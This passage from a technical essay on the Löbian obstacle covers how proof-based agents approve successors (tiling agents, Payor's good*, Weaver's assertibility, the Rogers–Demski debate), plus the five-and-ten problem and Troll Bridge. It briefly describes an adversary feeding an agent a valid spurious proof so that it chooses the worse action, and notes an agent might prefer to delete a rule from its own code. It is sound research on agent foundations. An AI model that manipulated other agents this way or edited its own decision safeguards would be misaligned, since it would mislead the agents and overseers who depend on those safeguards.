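Agent n finds this proof and does not press the button. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses it. Every theory in the sequence has therefore proved a false statement. Since P(n+1) states that a certain search succeeds, it is a Σ1 sentence, so none of these theories is Σ1-sound, even if all of them are consistent.

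With the descending theories T₂, T₁ and T₀, the agents press the button. The agent that uses T₀ has no lower theory to trust, so line 2 is missing and it has to press the button itself. A deadline has a similar effect, since the last agent to act before the deadline cannot leave the button to anyone else. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) present the two failures as a dilemma. In their model, simple designs either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself.

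A line of agents can sometimes avoid these failures, because it does not always need the full soundness schema. In the chocolate problem, consistency is enough. If X accepts a program that is not good, some finite chain leads to a refusal, and X's theory can prove this by checking each step of the chain. The theory would then prove both that the program is good and that it is not. So, assuming that every program answers the question about chocolate, an agent can approve a successor if its own theory proves the successor's theory consistent.

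An endless sequence of *sound* theories can meet this weaker requirement. Let the nth theory be PA plus the sentence "if m is the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF, then PA+(m−n) is consistent". This sentence is true whether or not ZF is consistent, because every theory PA+k is consistent if PA is sound. If ZF is in fact consistent, the nth theory proves that the next one is consistent by considering two cases:

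- If ZF has a contradiction, the nth theory knows that m is greater than n, since it can check the numbers up to n. Then PA+(m−n) is consistent, and it proves everything that the next theory assumes, so the next theory is consistent too.
- If ZF has no contradiction, the next theory is consistent because ZF proves all its axioms.

Agents that use these theories can accept one another forever in the chocolate problem, though each theory is weaker than the one before. In the button problem, they do not procrastinate, because a sound theory cannot prove that a later agent will press the button unless one actually will. An agent that knows the next theory is consistent can rule out a refusal that would show up after finitely many steps, but it cannot conclude from consistency alone that something will eventually happen.

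### Trust up to an unknown horizon

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction keeps the same theory in every generation. They call it parametric polymorphism. It adds to PA a new symbol κ, which stands for some natural number. The theory, T_κ, has no axiom that says which number. In place of the soundness schema, it has the axioms

> If κ > 0, then □φ → φ′,

where □ means provability in T_κ itself, and φ′ is φ with κ−1 in place of κ. A proof in T_κ thus counts as evidence, but only for a slightly weaker claim.

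We can show that the theory is consistent by induction on the value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so all theorems of T_κ are true. Suppose that all its theorems are true when κ is n. Then when κ is n+1, every provable φ is true with κ−1 in place of κ, which is what the new axioms require. So the axioms hold for n+1, and all the theorems are true there too. By induction, the theorems are true for every natural number κ, so any theorem that does not mention κ is true.

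An agent uses κ as a horizon, acting only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) Suppose it is considering an action that is safe for one step and creates a successor with the same theory and the same rule. The successor will act only if T_κ proves that nothing bad will happen in the κ steps that follow. The new axioms let the parent conclude that nothing bad will happen in the first κ−1 of those steps. Adding its own step gives the κ steps it had to prove safe, so it can approve the successor.

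From outside, we can see that these agents stay safe however many steps they take, because their theorems are true for every value of κ. The agents can't draw this conclusion themselves because they treat κ as a single unknown number.

In a discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, someone worried that the line of successors is still finite, because an agent would eventually discover that it had passed κ. The reply was that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always create a successor. However, some goals are hard to express this way. "Nothing bad happens within κ steps" works well, but "someone presses the button within κ steps" is false when κ is 0. Since 0 is a possible value, T_κ never proves this statement, even about an agent that is about to press the button.

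It is also hard to say what such an agent believes, because every plan it makes refers to κ, and no fact about the world determines κ. The construction shows that a theory can accept its own proofs in some useful form without becoming inconsistent, but few people would choose T_κ as a model of reasoning.

### Weaver's proposals

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, the mathematician Nik Weaver suggested relaxing the agent's rule for acting and leaving its theory unchanged. The agent may act if it proves that an action is safe, or that the action's safety is provable, or that it is provable that its safety is provable, and so on to any finite depth. This rule lets the agent use the lemma on the theorem prover's display. The agent can prove that the lemma has a proof. If it can also prove that the lemma implies safety, it can prove that safety is provable, which is enough under the relaxed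 rule.

The agent loses this advantage if the machine follows the same relaxed standard and displays a lemma after proving it at some unstated depth. The agent then knows only that the lemma is provable at some depth, which doesn't give it a proof at any particular depth. If the machine also displayed the depth, the agent could add one and continue. So along a chain of agents that rely on each other's work, the theory can keep its full strength, but a number attached to each result must still decrease. This rules out an endless chain in which every agent accepts a result from another and none has proved it.

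Weaver's main proposal, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), adds to PA a predicate A(φ), meaning "φ is assertible". Every true sentence is assertible (φ → A(φ)), and if φ and φ → ψ are both assertible, so is ψ, as with provability. According to Weaver, a system of this kind that is sound for arithmetic can in effect verify its own soundness, roughly by proving that everything it proves is assertible.

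This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the system does not have A(φ) → φ. It also does not assume the law of excluded middle for assertibility, that each sentence is either assertible or not. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. Without excluded middle, it does not follow that L is assertible. The system proves only that if L is assertible, so is a contradiction.

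The button problem returns for a line of agents if their system also has a rule that lets it infer φ once it has proved A(φ). The next agent either presses the button or has proved that someone will, and in both cases it is assertible that someone will. By the extra rule, the first agent infers that someone will, and so does every other agent. A system with this rule is therefore not Σ1-sound. Without the rule, an agent that knows its successor acts only on proofs of safety can conclude that the successor's actions are assertibly safe, but not that they are safe. The same gap remains if the standard of action is changed to "assertibly safe", because the successor's actions are then only assertibly assertibly safe.

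### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's own solution to the chocolate problem is to change what the agent has to prove about its successors. He replaces *good* with a new property, which can be written good*:

> X is good* if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □(Y is good*).

His agent takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □(Y is good*). The agent is good* if it takes the chocolate and accepts Y only when □(Y is good*). Both conditions follow from its definition, so the theory proves that the agent is good*, and the agent accepts a copy of itself.

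The definition of good* refers to itself, but only inside a box, so the diagonal lemma supplies such a property. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* worried that there might be infinitely many such properties and that agents built on different ones would reject each other. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because all of these properties are equivalent. Each definition mentions its own property only inside a box, so if two versions are *provably* equivalent, then a program has one exactly when it has the other. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the two versions are equivalent.

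Payor also uses Löb's theorem to show that if the theory proves that a program is good, it proves that the program is good*. The new agent therefore accepts every successor that the old design would accept, as well as the old design itself.

According to Payor, the old design failed because it required one proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length would be trustworthy. The new design requires a proof that whenever a successor appears, a proof of its safety will exist at that time. He offers this as his current theory and says he cannot crisply explain why it works. He also says someone had proposed the idea at least 13 years earlier.

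The agent proves only that its successors are good*, and to conclude that they are good in the original sense, we must assume from outside that the theory is sound. In a chain of programs where each accepts the next, the second program is provably good*. By soundness it is good*, so the third is provably good*, and so on to the end of the chain. Σ1-soundness is enough, because at each step we need to trust only a statement that a proof exists.

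Payor's agent is not safe with every consistent theory, although the old design was. Suppose Payor's agent uses PA + □⊥, which adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory proves that every sentence has a proof. It therefore proves that a program is good* as soon as it can prove that the program takes the chocolate. The agent would accept a program that takes the chocolate but accepts any successor, including one that refuses the chocolate. The old design with the same theory would reject that program. So Payor's agent can accept agents like itself, but it is safe only if its theory meets a higher standard than consistency, and the theory cannot prove that it meets that standard.

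Payor calls the result brittle. It works because he could insert another box exactly where the successor starts its own proof search, and a slightly different successor defeats it. One such successor accepts Y when it proves that *there is a proof* that Y is good*, so its rule has two boxes. To accept this successor, Payor's agent would have to prove, for every Y, that two boxes imply one. If Y refuses the chocolate, this amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥, which even PA+1 does not prove. Yet the successor is as reliable as Payor's agent if the theory is sound. Payor considered allowing any number of nested boxes but expected this to cause other difficulties. He would prefer a theory that tracked proof lengths or levels of self-trust, so that nobody had to add the extra box by hand.

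The method does not carry over to the button, though he thought it would adapt to every standard version of the problem he had seen. In the natural analogue, agent n is *fine* if it presses the button or if it is provable that agent n+1 is fine. Suppose each agent leaves the button alone when it can prove that the next agent is fine, and otherwise presses it. Then every agent is provably fine, for the same trivial reason as before, and nobody presses the button, even if the theory is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had rejected a similar idea, in which an action is acceptable if it is safe or provably acceptable. By Löb's theorem every action is then acceptable, including the unsafe ones. The chocolate problem differs because each program must take the chocolate *and* have provably good* successors, whereas the "or" in the button version lets every agent leave the pressing to the next.

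### Why FairBot does not meet the obstacle

Two FairBots that use the same theory also reason about each other's proofs, and Löb's theorem makes them cooperate. The theorem seems to help the FairBots and obstruct the other pair of agents, though both pairs use the same theory and have much the same abilities.

Two FairBots can cooperate without either assuming that the other's proofs are sound, but a parent has to assume this of its successor's proofs. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The first FairBot's theory proves □A → B, because the second FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of A. B is a different sentence from A and is about the program that found the proof, so B would follow even if the proof of A were mistaken. A parent needs □safe(b) → safe(b), where the same sentence occurs on both sides and nothing in the successor's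 code makes it true.

For two FairBots, the theory does prove an instance of the soundness schema, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), but it derives this from the two programs' rules, without assuming that proofs are reliable.

PrudentBot, however, accepts a FairBot only if it can prove that the FairBot's theory is consistent. If its test uses PA+2 instead of PA+1, it accepts the FairBot that uses PA+1 but not the one that uses PA+2, just as X₁ accepts X₀ but not a copy of itself.

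## Holding soundness as a belief outside the theory

The agents of the previous section cannot approve their equals because they may act only on what they can prove. A mathematician who reads a proof in PA, by contrast, takes its conclusion to be true, although PA cannot prove its own soundness and few mathematicians could name the stronger theory they are relying on. Morgan Rogers's *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent can likewise trust its proofs without proving that its theory is sound. On this view, the obstacle arises only because we ask the agent to prove soundness, which proof could never settle.

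### Rogers's argument

A theory consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them. To reach conclusions about the world, an agent also needs what Rogers calls a semantic map, which assigns things in the agent's environment to the theory's formulas. The theory is sound under a given map if its rules lead from true statements only to true statements. An agent that plays chess without knowing about castling may follow its rules of inference perfectly and still reach false conclusions, because its formulas do not fit the game it is playing.

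The next premise is that no theory contains its own map. Rogers first argued that a map can never be among the things it assigns to formulas, then corrected this to say that some maps might be, but a diagonal argument shows that not all of them can. Demski, who debated the post with Rogers in its comments, accepts the main point and connects it with Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language.

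Rogers adds that every reasoner already relies on a belief in soundness. An agent that acts on its own proof assumes that what it has proved holds in its environment, and it cannot prove this about itself or about a successor. Rogers considers this a condensed form of David Hume's problem of induction, that no purely logical argument justifies our expectations about the results of our actions.

The agent's belief that its theory L is sound is a belief about L, not an axiom of L. It gives the agent the same reason to accept the conclusion of a valid proof in L whether the agent or a subordinate found the proof. Nothing guarantees that the belief is true, so the agent should hold it tentatively and test it. When a conclusion turns out false, the agent can change the theory, the map or its degree of confidence. It can also learn in which situations its theory is reliable. Rogers finds this closer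 to how people reason than storing many statements, each with a probability.

### Demski's replies

Demski asked what the agent should do with this belief. If the belief affects what the agent does, we can write it as axioms by adding the soundness schema for L to L. The resulting theory, L′, proves that schema for L but cannot prove the same schema for itself, so an agent that acts on proofs in L′ still cannot approve another agent that does. If the belief does not affect what the agent does, it is only a "talisman", and the agent has the same proofs and makes the same refusals as the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described.

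Rogers had written that turning the belief into axioms would make L′ inconsistent. Demski pointed out that this happens only if the new axiom states that L *together with the axiom itself* is sound. An axiom stating only that L is sound does not cause the inconsistency. Rogers accepted the correction, which weakens the case for keeping the belief out of any formal theory.

Rogers answered the main objection by arguing that the agent needs to know only that the proofs its subordinate hands over are valid in L. The subordinate's other beliefs don't matter, and it could even use an inconsistent extension of L. When pressed for a design, Rogers proposed that both agents reason in L′ but accept only proofs in L. The extra axioms all refer to the semantic map, so the agents can easily recognise them and exclude them from these proofs.

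Demski replied that this restriction has to apply to someone. If it applies only to the subordinate, the agent has approved something that reasons less well than it does, which the obstacle never prevented. If it also applies to the agent, the agent isn't allowed to use its belief in L's soundness when deciding whether to delegate, so it can't justify delegating. In the chocolate problem, X₁ accepting X₀ is the first case, and X₀ rejecting its own copy is the second.

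The two then disagreed about what "trust" means. For Demski, one agent trusts another if it willingly relies on it for important tasks. Rogers thought that any definition under which an agent fails to trust itself must be bad, and preferred to say that an agent trusts another if it accepts the other's proofs. Whether the other then acts on those proofs as it should is a separate problem. Demski tried to reconcile the two views by distinguishing an agent's "aliefs", the principles that drive its actions, from its "beliefs", the principles it explicitly endorses. The simple agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper alieves L without believing it. Rogers adopted the terms and argued that an agent need only alieve what the other agent believes, but Demski could not see how this would let the first agent delegate.

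Much later, Demski wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, since the original paper claims only that Löb's theorem *naively* seems to present one. He added that he still did not understand Rogers's approach.

### A rule in place of an axiom

Expressing the belief as a rule of inference seems closer to what Rogers describes than L′ is. Once the agent has proved □φ, the rule lets it conclude φ. This is weaker than the axiom □φ → φ, because the agent can use it only after establishing that a proof exists. If L is Σ1-sound, the rule adds no theorems, because whenever L proves □φ, φ does have a proof in L. But the rule can save a lot of work. The agent that read a lemma on a theorem prover's display can use the lemma without finding the proof again.

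The rule does not help the agent delegate. Before it hands over a task, the agent has not proved □φ for any particular φ, so it has nothing to apply the rule to. Demski made the same distinction when he said that the obstacle concerns trusting proofs before you see them.

The rule also cannot safely cover agents that use it themselves. Let R be L with the added rule "from □_R φ, infer φ", where □_R means provability in R, including by this rule. Let φ be any sentence, true or false.

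| Line | L proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □_R □_R φ → □_R φ | The new rule turns a proof of □_R φ into a proof of φ |
| 2 | □_L □_R φ → □_R □_R φ | R includes L |
| 3 | □_L □_R φ → □_R φ | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □_R φ | Löb's theorem for L |

R includes L, so it also proves □_R φ, and its rule then gives φ. R therefore proves every sentence, even if L is sound. An agent may accept a report that a proof in L exists, but if it also accepts reports from agents that rely on such reports in the same way, it's possible that no one ever proved anything in L.

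An agent that demands the complete proof in L and checks it avoids this risk. So Rogers is right that an agent can use a finished proof without first proving L sound. Demski is also right that delegation is a problem, because believing that L is sound does not justify trusting an equal that relies on the same belief.

Rogers's proposal to test the belief works better for chess than for arithmetic. An agent that has never heard of castling will eventually see an opponent castle. But no finished computation will contradict the false theory PA + □⊥, for the same reason that a FairBot using it was safe against every opponent that halts. Searching for the contradiction it predicts will not refute it either, because the contradiction might always be found later. Demski had a related doubt, that a semantic map usually refers to things an agent cannot check, such as uncomputable facts about numbers.

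### Reasoners who believe things about their own beliefs

These difficulties can also arise for belief, as the logician Raymond Smullyan showed in *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986) and in a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided* (1987). He replaced the theory with a reasoner and proof with belief, so that □p means "the reasoner believes p, or will at some time believe it".

The puzzles take place on an island where knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones. A reasoner who knows this meets a native, who tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the sentence "the native is a knight", and let □k mean that the reasoner believes k. The native's statement leads her to believe k ↔ ¬□k, which is Gödel's equation. In arithmetic, the diagonal lemma provides this equivalence.

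Suppose the reasoner never believes anything false, and that she believes every tautology and everything that follows from her beliefs by modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q). If the native were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would come to believe, wrongly, that he is a knight. She is never wrong, so he must be a knight, and she will never believe it. We can follow this argument but she cannot, because it uses the premise that all her beliefs are true, which she cannot believe.

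Smullyan calls a reasoner *conceited* if she believes every instance of □p → p, the soundness schema for her own beliefs. Suppose the native tells her that she will never believe he is a knight (k). She reasons that if he is a knave, she will believe he is a knight, and then he must be one, since she makes no mistakes. She concludes that he is a knight. But now she believes what he said she never would, so he is a knave and her belief is false. As *Forever Undecided* points out, a reasoner who had not assumed her own infallibility would not have been led into this error. If she is also aware of her beliefs, so that she believes □p whenever she believes p, she contradicts herself, because after concluding k she believes □k, and hence ¬k.

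Believing only in one's own consistency is a weaker assumption, but it leads to the same result if the reasoner knows enough about herself. Suppose she also knows that her beliefs obey distributivity and internal necessitation. She can then reason, "If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will also believe that I believe it, and so I will believe that he is a knave. If I am consistent, I will therefore never believe that he is a knight, which is just what he said." If she believes that she is consistent, she concludes k, then □k, then ¬k. So a consistent reasoner of this kind, which Smullyan calls type 4, cannot believe that she is consistent once she has met the native. *Forever Undecided* likewise states Gödel's second theorem as a fact about consistent systems of type 4.

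In Smullyan's version of Löb's theorem, a doctor tells a patient that a cure will work if he believes it will. The patient believes the doctor, so he believes □c → c, where c is "the cure will work". That alone does not make him believe c. Then, on the island of knights and knaves, a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, you will believe that the cure will work." A type 4 reasoner can argue that if he ever believes the native is a knight, he will believe what the native said. He will also know that he believes the native is a knight, so he will believe □c, and therefore c. This is what the native said, so the native is a knight. The patient now believes the native is a knight, so he believes the cure will work, and if the doctor was right, it will.

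Whether Löb's theorem applies to belief in general depends on whether belief meets the conditions that these arguments use. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) lists four: necessitation, distributivity, internal necessitation, and a self-referential sentence of the kind the diagonal lemma supplies. The standard logics for knowledge and belief meet the first three. S5 and S4, the usual logics of knowledge, also have □A → A as an axiom, and KD45, the usual logic of belief, has ¬□⊥. By necessitation, the agent knows or believes these axioms. If the self-referential sentence is added, it follows by Löb's theorem that the agent believes everything. Ahrenbach concludes that none of these logics suits agents capable of self-reference, and proposes two weaker ones.

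The conclusion is too strong as a claim about the logics themselves, which are consistent. A single world that sees itself is a model of all three. In that model □k has the same truth value as k, so the native's statement would require k ↔ ¬k, which no assignment satisfies. The logics therefore exclude the native's statement rather than becoming inconsistent. Ahrenbach replies that logicians often add self-referential sentences to these logics anyway, because they define common knowledge by an equation that amounts to "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". But the unknown is not negated in that equation, and such equations have a solution in every model. In the sentence behind Löb's theorem, the unknown is in the "if" part of an "if … then", which works like a negation. The important question is whether a reasoner can form *that* sentence about its own beliefs. By the diagonal lemma, an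 agent always can if it reasons in arithmetic and its beliefs are the output of a program it can read.

We can add soundness to provability logic without contradiction if we give up necessitation. In 1976 Solovay described a second logic besides GL, which has all the theorems of GL and every instance of □A → A, but whose only rule is modus ponens. The contradiction in GL came from putting a box in front of □⊥ → ⊥, and this logic doesn't allow that step. If PA is sound, the second logic proves exactly those modal formulas that are true however we replace their letters with sentences of arithmetic. This is a precise version of what Rogers asks for, since it includes the soundness of PA as a truth about PA that no proof in PA may use. But it is the logic of an observer outside PA. If she acts on it, she relies on more than PA, and we can ask whether she trusts a second observer who does the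 same.

### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Rogers's premise that every reasoner already relies on soundness has a longer history in the philosophy of mathematics. Feferman described reflection principles as expressing evident consequences of assuming that all of a theory's theorems are correct. In *Reflecting on Incompleteness* (1991), he asked what else someone who has accepted certain concepts and principles ought to accept. Philosophers now use the name *implicit commitment thesis* for the view that accepting a theory brings such further commitments. The view is attractive because someone who accepted every axiom of PA but doubted that PA's theorems are true would seem confused.

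Walter Dean disputes the thesis in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015). Reflection can add a great deal to a theory, including principles that a person had reasons to leave out. A finitist, for example, accepts reasoning about particular finite objects but not reasoning that treats the natural numbers as a completed infinite whole. William Tait argued that finitist reasoning is captured by primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which allows induction only for properties that a simple kind of computation can check. But Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding uniform reflection for PRA to PRA gives full PA, with induction for every formula. If accepting PRA committed the finitist to uniform reflection, it would commit her to the reasoning she rejects.

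Dean calls a theory *epistemically stable* if someone can have a coherent reason for accepting it that does not oblige them to accept anything the theory doesn't prove. PRA seems to be stable for the finitist. She can accept each theorem of PRA when she sees its proof, without ever asserting the general principle that covers them all. She is then in much the same position as an agent that has the rule from the earlier subsection but not the axiom.

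Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai defend the thesis in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment* (2022) by deriving uniform reflection from assumptions that look weaker. Roughly, one assumption is that accepting a theory commits you to the truth of its *axioms*. The other is that your commitments stay the same between two presentations of a theory if elementary reasoning can prove them equivalent. This condition matters because Feferman's unusual description of PA gives the same axioms as the usual one, but PA cannot prove that it does. Since one can present PA with its theorems among its axioms, the commitment to axioms becomes a commitment to theorems. Someone who sides with Dean's finitist would have to answer that listing a theorem as an axiom can change a person's commitments. That answer is not absurd, because the general statement "all the axioms are true" becomes much stronger when the list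 includes every theorem.

If the thesis is right, it supports Rogers's premise but not the conclusion about equals. A person who accepts PA ought then to accept reflection for PA as well. Adding reflection to PA gives a stronger theory, and accepting that theory's soundness is a further commitment. Repeating the step produces the progression of theories that Turing and Feferman studied, with acceptance of each theory as the reason for moving to the next.

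### What one may believe without proving it

Cezary Cieśliński, in *The Epistemic Lightness of Truth* (2017), keeps the step from a theory to its soundness out of the theory's own theorems. He starts with a theory K, which could be PA, and adds a predicate B(φ), read "φ is believable". The predicate has two axioms and two rules:

- Every theorem of K is believable.
- If φ and φ → ψ are believable, so is ψ.
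- Having proved φ, one may infer B(φ).
- Having proved that φ(x) is believable for every number x, one may infer that the sentence "for every x, φ(x)" is believable.

Cieśliński holds that someone who accepts K and has proved B(φ) has a good reason to accept φ, and should accept it if there is no reason against it. The reasoner takes the step from B(φ) to φ outside the formal theory, which has no axiom B(φ) → φ.

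These principles are enough to make uniform reflection for K believable. Choose a formula φ(x), and let x and y be any numbers.

| Line | The enlarged theory proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If y codes a K-proof of φ(x), then φ(x) is believable | Theorems of K are believable |
| 2 | If y does not code such a proof, then "y does not code a K-proof of φ(x)" is believable | K can check y and prove this |
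| 3 | "If y codes a K-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)" is believable | It follows from what is believable in either case |
| 4 | "For all x and y, if y codes a K-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)" is believable | The last rule, applied twice |

The sentence in line 4 is uniform reflection. If K is PA, it implies that PA is consistent and that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so one may believe these too. The enlarged theory proves neither of these, nor any other new arithmetical sentence, because its axioms and rules remain correct if we read "believable" as true of every sentence. The same reading shows that the theory can never prove that a sentence is *not* believable.

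If the axioms of K are true, it is still safe to accept whatever the theory proves believable. We can show this by interpreting "believable" in stages. At stage 0, every sentence is believable. At each later stage, a sentence is believable if it is true under the previous stage's interpretation of the word. The axioms hold at every stage, and a proof that uses the two rules n times is correct from stage n onwards. An arithmetical sentence doesn't contain the word "believable", so its truth doesn't depend on the stage, and if the theory proves it believable, it is true.

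We can therefore design an agent that acts whenever it proves that an action is *believably* safe. If K is sound, this agent is safe, and it can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in K, because it finds reflection for K believable. A successor that used the agent's own rule would find every action believably safe, including those that K proves unsafe, if its theory proved B(⊥). To approve such a successor, the agent would therefore have to prove that ¬□B(⊥) is believable, where □ means provability in the enlarged theory.

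Suppose the agent could approve its equal by the standard of what is believable. If □B(⊥) were true, K would prove it, because it is a Σ1 sentence, which would make it believable. Then □B(⊥) and its negation would both be believable, and so would ⊥. The enlarged theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □B(⊥) → B(⊥). By Löb's theorem, it then proves B(⊥), and the agent may do anything. But if K is sound, the theory does not prove B(⊥), so the agent cannot approve its equal even by this standard.

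## Deciding when one's own theory might be inconsistent

So far, agents have used proofs mainly to learn about other programs. An agent choosing between actions must also work out what each would lead to. If it can read its own code, it may be able to prove which action it will take, and it must then reason about what would happen if it did something it provably won't do. This reasoning can go wrong even when there is no other player.

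### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that looks for a proof of some sentence of the form

> If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y,

where x is greater than y. If the program finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

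Surprisingly, the search does find something. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If □P, the agent takes the $5 | The agent's rule |
| 2 | If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5 | The bills' values |
| 3 | If the agent takes the $5, then "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true | The "if" part of the quoted sentence is false |
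| 4 | □P → P | Lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | P | Löb's theorem |

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, but P is true, because the agent never takes the $10. The proof contains no error, so thinking for longer would not help.

The first half of P is always true, and the second half is true exactly when the agent takes the $5. So P is equivalent to "the agent takes the $5", and the agent's rule amounts to Henkin's equation p ↔ □p, whose only solution is ⊤. The same equation makes FairBot cooperate with its copy. In both cases a proof makes its conclusion true, but here that costs the agent $5.

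*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses "P is provable" with "the agent's search finds a proof of P". These differ when the search is limited, and line 1 requires the second. As with FairBotₖ, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that if the limit is large enough, P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof that favours the $5. An agent could instead act on the first proof it finds about both payoffs, taking whichever bill has the higher payoff in that proof. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the direct proof of each bill's value is very short.

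But spurious proofs can be short too. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev imagines adding a long calculation to the part of the program that pays out the $10. A spurious proof can skip this calculation, which a direct proof must work through, so the agent may find the spurious proof first. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the general problem.

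Slepnev's main example is an agent that accepts proofs from another program after checking that they are valid. The other program looks for a proof that the worse action is best and passes it on if it finds one. By Löb's theorem it does find one, so it can use a valid proof to make the agent choose the worse action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists this among the weaknesses an adversary could exploit, and notes that the agent makes the same mistake if it finds the proof itself.

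### Playing chicken with the universe

The usual repair is for the agent to do anything that it can prove it will not do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls this playing chicken with the universe, and Vladimir Nesov, who helped develop the model, had formulated the rule earlier that year. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever one would have wanted to commit to beforehand.) The agent follows three steps:

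1. If the theory proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the theory proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the theory is PA. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would take it at step 1 and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it doesn't prove this. PA does prove that taking the $10 pays $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 pays $0, it would follow that the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA can't prove that either. PA therefore proves only the true payoffs, and the agent takes the $10.

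Let t be "the agent takes the $10", and suppose step 1 considers the $5 first. The agent then takes the $5 exactly when PA proves that it will take the $10, so the repair has replaced Henkin's equation with Gödel's, t ↔ ¬□t. The solution is ¬□⊥. If PA is consistent, the agent therefore takes the $10, but PA cannot prove that it will.

An agent that follows the rule cannot prove today what it will do tomorrow. This makes planning awkward, and the agent might prefer to delete the rule from its own code. Like FairBot with unlimited search, the agent also needs an oracle to determine whether a proof exists. Step 2 fails if the theory does not prove a payoff for every action.

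The rule can also be dangerous if the theory is not Σ1-sound. Suppose the agent uses PA + □⊥, which is consistent but proves that it can prove everything. This theory therefore proves that step 1 will select the first action the agent considers, and hence that the agent will not take the second. The agent then takes the second action, however bad it is. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that considered the $10 first would take the $5.

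Even with PA, the rule has an odd effect. Since t is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the agent takes the $5 only at world rank 0, where PA is inconsistent. So when the agent works out what follows from taking the $5, it is working out what happens in a world where PA is inconsistent. This does no harm here, because the bill is worth $5 in that world too, but it matters when a payoff depends on whether PA is consistent.

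### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes such a case. An agent wants to get across a river, and can either use a bridge or wade through the stream. A troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent. (This troll has nothing to do with TrollBot.)

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent crosses** | +10 | −10 |
| **Agent takes the stream** | 0 | 0 |

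The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing pays +10, and otherwise takes the stream. Demski's agent checks a longer list of possible payoffs but crosses under the same condition. This rule already includes the repair, because a PA proof that the agent doesn't cross would make it cross. A false supposition implies anything, so PA would also prove that crossing pays +10.

Let c be "the agent crosses" and b be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

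| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If c, then □(if c, the payoff is +10) | The agent crosses only after finding this proof |
| 2 | c → □c | Internal necessitation, since c is equivalent to a boxed sentence |
| 3 | (□b ∧ c) → □⊥ | By lines 1 and 2, PA would prove that the agent crosses and gets both +10 and −10 |
| 4 | If □b and c, the payoff is −10 | Line 3 and the troll's rule |
| 5 | □b → b | Line 4 |
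| 6 | b | Löb's theorem |

So PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge collapses. Since b is provable, line 3 also implies that the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the agent takes the stream and gets 0, while a program that crossed unconditionally would get 10.

We can also solve for c directly. "Crossing yields +10" means that if the agent crosses, PA is consistent, so the agent's rule is c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥). Replacing c on the right with ⊤ gives □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. So PA proves c ↔ □⊥, which means that the agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent.

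### A stronger theory or a fairer troll

Everything PA has proved here is true. The sentence b is an "if … then" whose "if" part is false, so it can be true even if the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would collapse. He has no objection to the decision itself, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs in PA can't establish that. An agent that could prove nothing about the bridge would also take the stream, but it would have a better reason, since it wouldn't be certain of a collapse.

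Adding a consistency axiom lets the agent cross this bridge, because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent and therefore that crossing yields +10. But if the troll instead tests whether PA+1 is consistent, the same six lines apply, with PA+1 in place of PA. An agent that uses PA+n crosses only if the troll tests a theory lower in the tower. In the chocolate problem, X₁ could likewise accept X₀ but not a copy of itself. Adding an axiom which states that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent doesn't help either, since it makes the theory inconsistent. An agent using the resulting theory would cross, and the bridge would be destroyed if the troll tested that same theory.

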